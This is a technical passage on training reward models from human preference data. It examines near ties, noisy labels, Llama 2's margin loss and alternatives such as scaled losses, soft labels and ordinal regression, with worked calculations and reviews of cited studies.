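Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about near ties in an influential early study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models, all 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, on Anthropic's 170,000 human comparisons, keeping a tenth for validation. Each model saw the same training data in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models.

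In one near tie, a user asked for help with a running routine. Both responses asked what kind of running or programme the user had in mind, and the average reward gap between them was 0.0027. At the other extreme, one response refused to give a singer's home address and the other supplied it. The average gap was 9.16, which means odds of more than 9,000 to 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. About a quarter of all training pairs had a negative average gap, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label.

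Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone:

| Slice of the training data | Average score gap | Result on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Negative | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% | Around zero | About 50%, the same as chance |
| Remaining 60% | Positive | Much better than chance |

Training on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences did not give the best result. Training loss fell quickly on these pairs while validation loss rose, which the team attributes to the model learning superficial patterns. Using soft labels instead of definite winners helped considerably. A margin is an amount subtracted from the score gap in the loss, so that the model must separate the responses further. Adding one helped only slightly on these pairs, but combining it with soft labels worked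 particularly well. The margin also improved accuracy when the model was trained on all the data.

When the team reversed the labels in the lowest fifth, reward models trained on those pairs improved. They also asked GPT-4 to judge the validation pairs. It agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% in a group near zero, and 16.4% in the 500 weakest. The last figure suggests that many of the weakest labels were mistakes, or at least choices that few people would share.

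The experiment on the slice around zero is too narrow to settle whether near ties should be discarded. Wang and colleagues selected these pairs because ten reward models did not consistently favor either response, so another reward model of the same kind was unlikely to learn a consistent preference from them. The validation set also contained pairs of every strength, so a model could learn something about small differences in style and still score badly because it could not tell a refusal from a harmful answer. A better test would add near ties to a set of clear pairs and measure accuracy on close pairs that several people had judged.

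Reversing labels can also remove real information. Suppose 70% of people prefer cautious answers to a certain kind of question and 30% prefer direct ones. A good reward model scores the cautious answers about 0.85 higher, so every label from the minority has a strength of −0.85 and looks like an error. If developers reverse those labels, they remove the disagreement that keeps the score gap from growing without limit.

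The cleaned data improved later training. Wang and colleagues trained policies against the different reward models without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With ordinary reward models, or ones with only a margin added, the policy's divergence from the starting model rose sharply and erratically late in training, while with reversed or softened labels it rose steadily. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with reversed or softened labels clearly better on harmful prompts, with smaller gains on helpful ones. But the softened labels were on pairs with negative strength, so these results concern suspected errors more than near ties.

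### Replacing real preferences with exact ties

Adding forced choices on purpose is a more direct way to measure the harm they do. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large AI-rated dataset, with pairs of equally rated responses. Ordinary DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, had to treat one response in each of these pairs as the winner.

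Their own method, PLC-DPO, gives each pair three weights, according to whether its label looks correct, reversed or uninformative. The weights depend on the score gap the policy currently implies, relative to a running average. The correct weight multiplies the usual loss, the reversed weight multiplies the same loss with the winner and loser swapped, and the uninformative weight multiplies log(1 + e^|m|), where m is the score gap. This last term is lowest at m = 0, so it pulls the two scores together.

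The table gives each method's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same altered data, averaged over three benchmarks. A reward model judged the responses. RE-PO is a competing method that can keep or reverse a label but has no option for ties.

| Share of pairs replaced by ties | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8 | 58.3 |
| 5% | 45.1 | 60.7 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 51.3 | 64.4 |
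| 30% | 51.6 | 68.5 |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points when ties with arbitrary winners replaced real preferences in the training data. Arbitrary winners evidently do damage that a suitable loss can reduce. The figures don't show how much DPO itself deteriorated, though, because PLC-DPO was trained on the altered data too. Some of any decline could also come from losing real preferences rather than from adding ties.

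It is less clear how PLC-DPO achieved this. When Cho and colleagues used exact ties to test a model trained on the unaltered data, the average weight for an uninformative label was 0.094, barely above the 0.084 for ordinary pairs, and the weight for a correct label was still 0.711. The model identified exact ties only slightly better than chance. Training on ties may have improved this, since with 5% ties the net weight in favour of the given label was 4.5 times smaller on the added pairs.

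On ordinary data, the option to treat a pair as a tie made little difference. Removing it lowered the average win rate over four benchmarks from 58.97% to 57.56%, whereas removing the option to reverse a label lowered it to 51.62%. Across three random seeds, results had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 7 points, depending on the benchmark, so the small loss from removing ties could be chance. Forcing choices between equally good responses can clearly do harm when there are enough such pairs, but wrong labels seem to have been the bigger problem in the original data.

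### Why studies disagree about hard pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, asked whether developers should train mainly on easy pairs or hard ones. They call a pair hard if an AI model gave its two responses similar ratings. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than 1 point apart. The researchers divided the dataset into three levels of difficulty, took 5,000 pairs from each and trained a Llama 3 model on each set with DPO. The model trained on the easiest pairs did best and the one trained on the hardest did worst.

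Pang and colleagues suggest this happens because very similar responses can make training unstable, in which case the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response fall. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it can improve even while the model becomes less likely to write the response people chose.

Their method still uses the harder pairs. It trains the model with DPO on the easier pairs, then trains it to imitate the chosen responses in the harder ones. It outperformed ordinary DPO on three benchmarks with AI judges. This shows that the text in close pairs can be valuable, but not that the preference labels are, since imitating either response might help if both are good. Training on the rejected responses instead would test whether the labels contributed anything.

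Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They measured how much higher a DPO-trained model scored the chosen response than the rejected one, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, usually to train a different model. Across four datasets, training reward models and policies on this subset gave better results than training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

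The team argues that pairs with small gaps produce large gradients and so teach the model more. But a randomly labelled pair can produce as large a gradient as one that reflects a real preference. The team also measures the gap with the model used to select pairs, not the model being trained. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to its reference model, so every pair has a gap of zero and the same gradient weight of ½.

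Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed gap, so a gap of −3 comes before a gap of 0, and the smallest gaps are not necessarily near zero. If many gaps are negative, the selected 10% will consist of pairs where the selecting model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. These resemble the pairs that gave worse-than-chance results in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Both results can still be right. Wang and colleagues' reward models had trained on the labels they contradicted, so a negative gap was a strong sign the label was wrong or unusual. Qi and colleagues used a model that had generally learned its preferences elsewhere, so a negative gap could also mean that the label would correct a weakness in the model. Three of Qi and colleagues' four datasets were synthetic, and their labels may have been more consistent than those from Anthropic's crowdworkers. A surprising label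 is more likely to be worth learning from when the labels are less noisy.

A pair can also be hard because a network represents the two responses too similarly. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) contrasts near-duplicates with pairs such as a correct program and one with a subtle bug. People may strongly prefer the correct program, but if the network barely distinguishes the two programs, the standard Bradley–Terry loss gives only a small update. The paper proposes giving more weight to pairs with similar representations. This makes sense for its datasets, which exclude equally rated responses and consist mostly of pairs that were labelled by people or carefully curated. In a dataset full of near-duplicates, the same change would amplify noise.

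| Study | What counts as a hard or close pair | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reward models trained on the labels see little difference | Training on these pairs alone gives chance accuracy |
| Pang and colleagues | An AI model gave both responses similar ratings | DPO does worse on them, but imitating the chosen response helps |
| Qi and colleagues | Another model scores the chosen response only slightly higher, or lower | The hardest 10% usually beat the full dataset |
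| *When Distance Distracts* | The network represents both responses similarly | The standard loss learns too little from meaningful differences |

None of these definitions measures how evenly a large group of people would split over a pair. A model or an AI rater can give two responses equal scores even when people would easily agree on which is better. The studies therefore offer little direct evidence about near ties in human preference, but they show that a small gap between a model's scores is a poor reason by itself to keep or discard a pair.

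### When to discard near ties

The best argument for discarding near ties is that a user loses little by getting the slightly worse of two almost equally good responses. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) points out that the usual loss ignores the size of the difference in reward. In its example, a model assigns a probability of 50% to the right choice in a pair with a large difference, and 8% in a pair with a negligible one. The loss pushes the model to correct the first pair with a strength of 0.50 and the second with a strength of 0.92, so training concentrates on the mistake that matters less. The paper proposes weighting each pair by the difference in reward. That works well in optimisation problems where a program can calculate the reward, but with human preferences, developers don't know the difference and are training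 the reward model to estimate it.

Discarding pairs because annotators disagreed about them makes a reward model exaggerate preferences. Suppose three people judge each pair and developers keep only the pairs on which all three agree. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response, all three annotators will choose it 21.6% of the time and all three will reject it 6.4% of the time, so it wins 77% of the remaining pairs. The odds in its favor rise from 1.5 to about 3.4, which is 1.5 cubed. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it triples. A 73% preference would look like a 95% one. The filter makes the labels look more reliable, but the exaggeration matters because a policy trained against the reward model responds to the size of score gaps as well as their direction.

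Developers who discarded near ties would also lose many of the distinctions that matter for a good model. Close pairs become more common as policies improve, as they did for Llama 2. A reward model trained only on obvious contrasts may tell a good answer from a bad one but not a very good answer from a good one. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out hard pairs made DPO worse on tests of truthfulness, where a single false detail can separate two otherwise similar responses.

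Near-duplicates are the easiest pairs to drop, because developers can often identify them before paying for labels and the information formula suggests that little is lost. Close calls between substantially different responses are worth keeping if annotators are reasonably careful and their errors don't all favor the same kind of response. When training on a limited budget, it is usually better to label many varied pairs once than to label a few pairs repeatedly. Close pairs in a test set need repeated labels, because measuring accuracy on them requires knowing which response most people prefer, and that can take dozens or hundreds of votes per pair.

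## What does the margin in Llama 2's loss do, and did it help?

Developers can keep close pairs in the training data and use a margin to mark which preferences are strong. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues subtracted this margin from the score gap inside the loss. The margin raised the accuracy of their helpfulness model by about half a percentage point, but it also pushed scores further apart than the annotators' choices justified. Meta dropped it from Llama 3.

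### How the margin changes training

With a margin m, the loss for one preference pair is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The value of m depends on how much better the annotator rated the chosen response. Touvron and colleagues tried one set of smaller values and one of larger values. The table also shows how strongly training on each pair pushes its two scores apart when they are equal.

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Push | Large margin | Push |
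|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The push is the slope of the loss. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and here z is the score gap minus m, so the push towards a wider gap is

σ(m − gap)

This is the ordinary loss shifted by the margin m. Its gradient with respect to the gap is the same for a pair with a gap of 4 and a margin of 3 as for a pair with a gap of 1 and no margin.

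The margin loss never stops pushing the two scores apart, even after the gap between them reaches m, so m is not a target. For a "significantly better" response, m is 3, and at a gap of 3 the push is still 0.50, as strong as the ordinary loss applies to two responses with equal scores. A hinge loss, another common way to enforce a margin, would stop pushing at that point. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated in HelpSteer2-Preference that a pair with a gap of 3 and a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary loss. They worry that such high losses could lead a model away from predictions it already gets right.

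The margin matters most once the model has learned the easy distinctions, because it stops near ties from dominating the later part of training. Suppose the model scores the better response in a clear pair 3 points higher than the other, and scores the two responses in a near tie equally. Under the ordinary loss, the clear pair pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for the near tie. With a margin of 3 on the clear pair, both push with a strength of 0.50.

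The margin does this without making the near ties any less noisy. Pairs rated "negligibly better" have a margin of zero, so they contribute the same gradient as before, and an annotator's arbitrary choice still moves the scores in a random direction. Only their weight relative to clearer pairs falls. That can still help, because AdamW, the optimiser Meta used, scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. If clear pairs contribute more to the gradient, near ties account for a smaller share of each update.

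The margin adds little to the harm done by wrong labels on clear pairs. If an annotator marks the wrong response as "significantly better" when the model already scores the right one 3 points higher, the label pushes against that gap with a strength of 0.95 under the ordinary loss and 0.998 with a margin of 3. The increase is small because the push can never exceed 1. For a correct label on the same pair, the margin raises the push from 0.05 to 0.50.

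### Why the score gaps become too large

With a margin, the best score gap is no longer the log-odds of the choice. Suppose a share q of labels favour A, the rest favour B, and every label has the same margin. Labels for A widen the gap g between A's score and B's with a strength of σ(m − g), and labels for B narrow it with a strength of σ(m + g). The loss is lowest where the two balance:

q · σ(m − g) = (1 − q) · σ(m + g)

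Writing k for the odds q / (1 − q), this gives a quadratic equation in e^g, with the solution

e^g = [(k − 1) + √((k − 1)² + 4k·e^(−2m))] / (2e^(−m))

With no margin, this reduces to e^g = k, so g is the usual log-odds. When m is large and A has a clear majority, g is close to m + log(k − 1), so the margin widens the gap by nearly m.

| Share of labels favouring A | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 | Share that the last gap would normally imply |
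|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 | 91% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 | 98.4% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 | 99.4% |

A 60% majority with a margin of 3 therefore looks slightly stronger than a 90% majority without one. This could happen in practice, since MultiPref's annotators recorded significant preferences in both directions for 11% of pairs. On such pairs, the margin would make the reward model confident about the questions that divide people most.

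With the KL penalty β at 0.5, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the best policy's odds of writing A rather than B by 81, and a gap of 5.08 multiplies them by about 26,000. Developers could not fully undo this effect by raising β or shrinking all the scores by a single factor, because a margin of 3 makes the gap nearly six times as large for a 60% majority but only 2.3 times as large for a 90% majority.

These are the gaps at which the loss would be lowest with unlimited data. Touvron and colleagues trained for only one pass through their data, so their model's gaps may have been much smaller, but the direction of the error is still clear. In a forced choice, the probabilities of choosing A and B must add up to 1. If σ(gap − m) were a probability, two responses with equal scores and a margin of 3 would each win 4.7% of the time, leaving more than 90% unaccounted for.

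### Votes weighted by strength

There is a reasonable case for giving up calibrated probabilities. The ordinary loss measures how consistently people choose a response, while users may care more about how much better it is. In the earlier example, 99% of people prefer a corrected typo, but only slightly. The ordinary loss gives it a gap of 4.60, more than twice the 2.20 for a "significantly better" response that 90% prefer. With Meta's large margins, the gaps become 5.59 and 5.08, so the typo correction still has the larger gap, but by much less.

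The margin can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose 55% of annotators find A slightly better and 45% find B significantly better. The ordinary loss puts A ahead by 0.20. With the large margins, each label for B changes the scores more than each label for A, and B finishes ahead by 0.21. If the majority's preference for A were only "negligible", a significant preference for B among 35% of annotators would put B ahead.

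That may well be the better outcome, since the people who slightly prefer A lose little when they get B. But the result depends on how the developers convert words into numbers. With Meta's small margins, the same 55–45 split leaves B ahead by only 0.04, which is practically a tie. Nothing in the annotators' answers shows that "significantly better" should count for 3 rather than 1, or that the steps between ratings should be equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects to hand-set margins for this reason, calling the changes to the loss arbitrary and saying it is unclear what assumptions about human preferences would lead to them.

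### The accuracy results

Touvron and colleagues compared helpfulness models trained with no margin, small margins and large margins. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test pairs, in percent.

| Annotator's rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
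| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The largest gains were on the clearest pairs, as expected from the gradient. Tripling the margins raised the score on those pairs by another 0.3 points but lowered it by 0.7 points on the closest pairs, so the large margins did no better overall than the small ones. Touvron and colleagues conclude that larger margins help on clear pairs and hurt on similar ones.

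The small margins also raised accuracy by 0.5 points on the closest pairs, whose own margin was zero. This gain could easily be chance. If it is real, the model must have learned something from clearer pairs that also applies to close ones, such as which kinds of detail make an answer helpful.

The sampling error depends on the size of the test set. Meta collected 14 batches of helpfulness and safety annotations and held out 1,000 examples from each batch. That suggests up to 14,000 helpfulness test pairs, or perhaps half as many if each batch's 1,000 examples were split between the two kinds of data. The standard error of a single accuracy p on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n).

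All three models were scored on the same pairs, which makes the comparison between them more precise. Only pairs that two models rank differently affect the difference in their accuracy, so if they rank a share d of the n pairs differently, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). The last column of the table uses d = 10%, which is a guess.

| Test pairs | Standard error of one accuracy near 62.5% | Standard error of the difference between two models |
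|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 7,000 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 14,000 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

The overall gain of 0.5 points is then just under two standard errors if the test set is the largest plausible size, and about 1.3 standard errors if it has half as many pairs. The gain is more likely than not real, but a repeat of the experiment could plausibly find no gain.

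The gain of 1.6 points on "significantly better" pairs is more convincing. At most a third of the 14,000 test pairs, or about 4,600, can have had this rating, because otherwise the model's overall accuracy would have been higher than 62.5%. The gain is more than three standard errors if there were 4,600 such pairs, but only about 1.6 standard errors if there were 1,000. On the closest pairs, the drop from 54.5% to 54.3% would be less than one standard error even if all the test pairs had been near ties. The evidence that large margins hurt on similar responses is therefore weak, and comes mainly from the comparison with the small margins.

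These estimates also leave out the randomness of training. Two reward models whose training differs only in the order of the data will not get identical results. Touvron and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars and don't give the number of test pairs with each rating.

The Llama 2 paper also doesn't report a model trained with the same margin on every pair, which would show whether the ratings mattered. A constant margin would also keep easy pairs contributing to the gradient for longer, and that alone might improve accuracy. The paper doesn't specify which set of margins the final helpfulness model used, although that model's accuracy on the two clearest ratings, 80.7% and 67.5%, is the same as the large-margin model's.

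More importantly, Touvron and colleagues do not report results for chat models trained with each version of the reward model. They argue that, all else being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. That condition does not hold here, because the margin also changed the distribution of the scores.

### A second test, with ratings from GPT-4

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, tried the same loss on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The dataset records only which response was preferred, so they had GPT-4 rate the strength of each preference on a four-point scale much like Meta's. The margin raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had rated and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's own test set.

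The team calls this a substantial improvement, which seems generous for gains of 1.3 and 0.9 points without error bars. The gains do agree with Meta's result in direction and rough size. However, the ratings came from GPT-4, a strong AI model, so they may have conveyed some of its own judgment about the responses as well as information about human preferences.

Qin and colleagues also designed a margin that needs no ratings. They calculate the average score gap in the current batch of training pairs and use it as the margin for every pair whose gap is below that average. Pairs above it keep the ordinary loss. They report that this also improves accuracy.

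This method adds a margin to very different pairs than Meta's method does. A near tie or a wrongly labelled pair will often have a below-average score gap, so it gets a margin, while a pair that the model already separates well gets none. If both methods help, some of the benefit may come from pushing scores apart in general, which has little to do with how strongly people prefer one response. Training with a constant margin would be a simple way to test this.

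### Scores that split into two groups

Touvron and colleagues plotted the three models' scores for responses in the test set. With a margin, the scores moved towards the extremes and formed two peaks, one high and one low. The larger margins made the split more pronounced.

The training data may explain why the scores formed two groups instead of one wide spread. Most responses appear in only one pair, as either the preferred or the rejected response. A model can satisfy most of the margins by giving good responses one high score and bad responses one low score, and few comparisons require scores in between. If each response had appeared in several pairs, preferred in some and rejected in others, satisfying the margins would have required intermediate scores more often.

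Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change, and recommend more work on calibrating rewards. They mention proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes a response more likely if its score is above the algorithm's prediction and less likely if it is below. Once most of a policy's responses score in the upper group, the differences among them may be too small to guide further improvement, while an occasional response in the lower group triggers a large correction. Rescaling the scores to a standard average and spread would not help much, because their distribution would still have two peaks.

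Rejection sampling, Llama 2's other training method, was less exposed to this problem. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and developers fine-tune it on the one that the reward model scores highest. Stretching the scores makes no difference as long as the same response comes first. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four versions of the chat model trained with human feedback, then added PPO. So the margin's small gain in accuracy could help throughout, while its effect on the distribution of scores mattered mainly in the last stage.

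In another experiment in the Llama 2 paper, people rated individual answers from 1 to 7, and the reward models gave higher average scores to higher-rated answers. Touvron and colleagues therefore describe the models as well calibrated with human preferences, but the result only shows that scores rise with quality. A model whose score gaps were all twice as large as they should be would pass the same test.

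Qin and colleagues view wide gaps more favourably. They interpret the gaps clustered around zero in their ordinary reward models as a lack of confidence, and the wider gaps from the margin loss as a sign of better discrimination. But the margin widens gaps by design, so wider gaps are not good evidence of improvement. We should also expect small gaps from a model that predicts human choices only 61% of the time. If it were well calibrated and all its gaps were the same size, each would be about 0.45.

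### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta removed the margin a year later but otherwise kept Llama 2's reward model loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but gives no figures comparing the loss with and without the margin.

The explanation is plausible. A rating of "significantly better" gives the reward model information that is hard to learn from the choices when there are few examples. With many examples, the consistency of people's choices already shows which preferences are strong, so the margin adds little.

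Meta made another change that would have made the margin less useful. Annotators still rated their preferences on four levels, now "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better", but the team trained only on pairs with the top two ratings. The Llama 3 paper describes this filtering as following Llama 2, although Llama 2's margins also included values for the lower two ratings. In the large set of margins, the top two ratings have values of 3 and 2, which give pushes of 0.95 and 0.88 when the scores are equal, so a margin could hardly have distinguished between the remaining pairs.

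Llama 3 is therefore weak evidence that preference strength is useless. The margin gives clear pairs more weight relative to near ties, and filtering goes further and gives near ties no weight. Meta still paid annotators to rate how strongly they preferred one response, and used the ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

It also found a better source of close comparisons. For some prompts, annotators improved the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The team then ranked the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Even when the edited response is very similar to the original, the label is much more reliable than a forced choice between two similar responses, because the edit was meant to improve the original.

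Calibrated scores also mattered less for Llama 3. The team used the reward model mainly to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to a prompt and to find high-quality training examples. It then trained the policy with DPO, which it found needed less computing power than PPO for large models and performed better. Stretched scores would therefore have done less harm than in Llama 2. This suggests that Meta dropped the margin because it had stopped helping, as the team says, rather than because of the two peaks.

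### Margins in 2025 and 2026

Few published reward models have adopted Llama 2's margin. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced a family of openly available reward models, tested several losses meant to widen the score gap, including a hinge loss and one with a fixed margin, but settled on the standard Bradley–Terry loss. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, uses the standard loss and removes equal or nearly equal pairs, much as Llama 3 did.

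For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA collected ratings of preference strength and trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with a loss multiplied by those ratings instead of one with a margin. It cited its own earlier tests, in which multiplying worked better. *AdaJudge* (2026) weights each pair by the square root of preference strength, so that the strongest preferences don't dominate.

Papers use the word "margin" for different methods. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a comparison model with what it calls a Bradley–Terry loss with margin, an idea taken from an earlier reward model, INF-ORM. Its formula multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 instead of subtracting these values from the score gap. If all the labels on a pair have the same weight, multiplying the loss changes how much the pair counts but not the gap at which its loss is lowest, which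 is still 2.20 for a 90% majority.

Subtracted margins are now used mainly in research that replaces Meta's fixed values with ones that adapt during training. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the ordinary loss for treating every pair alike, however much the two responses differ in quality. *APLOT* (2025) also proposes adaptive margins, which it describes as little explored in preference learning. Lambert still presents the Llama 2 loss as the main example of training on preference strength in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, but writes that the practice has not become standard. Companies with closed models rarely publish their reward-model losses, so some may use a margin without disclosing it.

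## How else can the strength of a preference be used?

Besides subtracting a margin, developers can multiply the loss by the annotator's rating, turn the rating into a soft label, or train a model to predict the rating itself. All three usually give strong preferences more influence than slight ones. In the first, "much better" means that the pair deserves more weight; in the second, that most people would agree with the choice; and in the third, that the two scores should be far apart.

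### Multiplying the loss

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced the scaled loss in 2024, in HelpSteer2-Preference:

−m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Training on a "much better" pair has roughly the same effect as including it three times in the dataset.

The table gives the team's loss values for a slight and a strong preference. In the first two rows, the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, so the ranking is right. In the last two, it scores the chosen response 3 points lower.

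| Annotator's rating | Chosen score minus rejected score | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Much better | 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Slightly better | −3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Much better | −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The scaled loss is highest when the model gets a strong preference badly wrong, and stays fairly low when the ranking is right. Wang and colleagues worried that the margin loss, by contrast, can be high even on correctly ranked pairs. That worry seems overstated, because the gradient from such a pair still widens a gap that already has the right sign. It could damage correct rankings only through its effect on other pairs.

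The scaled loss is more sensitive than a margin to wrong labels on strong preferences. In the earlier example of a wrong label on a clear pair with a gap of 3, the push in the wrong direction is 2.86 with the scaled loss and just under 1 with a margin. Wang and colleagues reply that annotators make most of their mistakes on slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights least. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of slight and strong preferences, and 30% of the slight ones and 5% of the strong ones are wrong. Wrong labels then make up 17.5% of the data but only 11% of the total weight. If 25% of the strong preferences were wrong, the weighting would barely help, because wrong labels would make up 27.5% of the data and 26% of the total weight.

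When annotators disagree about a pair, the scaled loss works as a weighted vote. The best score gap is

log(total weight of votes for A / total weight of votes for B)

In the earlier example, 55% of annotators found A slightly better and 45% found B significantly better. With weights of 1 and 3, the scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.90, compared with 0.21 under Llama 2's large margins. The loss therefore assumes that one "significantly better" vote counts as much as three "slightly better" votes, a ratio as arbitrary as the size of Llama 2's margins.

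When everyone gives a pair the same strength rating, the weights do not change the best score gap for that pair, so the corrected typo that 99% of people slightly prefer still gets a larger gap than a response that 90% find much better. The scaled loss mostly changes which pairs a network learns from when it cannot fit them all, and does little to make the score gap reflect how much people care.

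### The comparison on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models with each loss on 6,766 pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. The second row shows models that they had first trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
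|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss came first both times, which is stronger evidence than a single win. The model trained on helpfulness ratings already scored 93.0, and only the scaled loss improved on that score.

But the leads are small, and the team chose its models partly by their RewardBench scores. For each loss, it tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the best result. Picking the highest of up to twelve scores favours the loss with the most variable results. The gain was also uneven across tasks. Without earlier training on ratings, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on difficult chat questions but lost by 1.9 points on reasoning.

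The choice of loss made no clear difference to a trained policy's responses. The team adapted all three losses to DPO, and the resulting policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judges answers to difficult user questions. The 95% confidence intervals extend more than 2 points on either side of each score.

### Soft labels

A soft label converts the rating into a probability p that the chosen response is better:

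−p · log σ(gap) − (1 − p) · log σ(−gap)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example target probabilities p for four ratings, from strongest to weakest. The push towards a wider gap is p − σ(gap), which reaches zero when the gap equals log(p / (1 − p)). The target gaps for these four ratings are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If a pair's gap exceeds its target, the loss pulls the scores back together, which neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss does.

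Soft labels limit the damage from near ties. An arbitrary choice with a soft label of 0.65 pushes two equal scores apart with a strength of 0.15, compared with 0.50 if the choice were labelled a definite winner.

Using a soft label assumes that a weak preference is also a contested one, so that about a quarter of people would disagree with a choice rated "slightly better". This is false for the corrected typo, because nearly everyone prefers the corrected version. The soft label gives it a score gap of about 1.07, but the log-odds of people's choices are 4.60. That is an error if the developer wants scores to predict choices, though a developer who wants scores to show how much an improvement matters may prefer the smaller gap.

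Soft labels can also count disagreement twice. Suppose 90% of annotators call A significantly better and 10% call B significantly better. The votes already reflect the disagreement, and a plain Bradley–Terry model would give a reward gap of 2.20. Replacing each vote with a soft label of 0.95 for the preferred response lowers the average target for A to 0.86 and the gap to 1.82. Soft labels make more sense when a dataset has a single label per pair and developers have good reason to think its strength predicts how many people would agree.

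### Ordinal regression

*Beyond Binary Preferences* trains reward models to predict the preference rating using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings. The method divides the range of possible score gaps into bands, one for each rating, with a central band for ties. It learns the thresholds between the bands during training, along with the scores.

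An annotator's impression of the gap is the model's score gap plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and the rating is whichever band the impression falls into. If the band for "slightly better" runs from threshold ζ₁ to threshold ζ₂, then

P(slightly better) = σ(ζ₂ − gap) − σ(ζ₁ − gap)

The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's rating. The next table shows the predicted ratings of A compared with B, using invented thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

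| Rating of A | Band | A and B score the same | A scores 1 higher | A scores 3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Below −3 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 19.5% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 19.5% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 13.5% | 25.8% | 31.8% |
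| Much better | Above 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 50.0% |

For a rating whose band runs from a to b, differentiating the loss gives a simple expression for the push towards a wider gap:

σ(a − gap) + σ(b − gap) − 1

The push is zero in the middle of the band, so a "slightly better" label pulls the gap towards 1.0 from either side. The top band has no upper limit, so the second term is 1 and the push is σ(3 − gap), the same as in a margin loss with a margin of 3. Llama 2's margin is therefore a correct probability model for the highest rating, and the probability missing from the margin loss is that of the other ratings.

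The table below compares the push from one label under all five losses. The margins and weights are 1 and 3, the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95, and the thresholds are those above. A negative number means the label narrows the gap.

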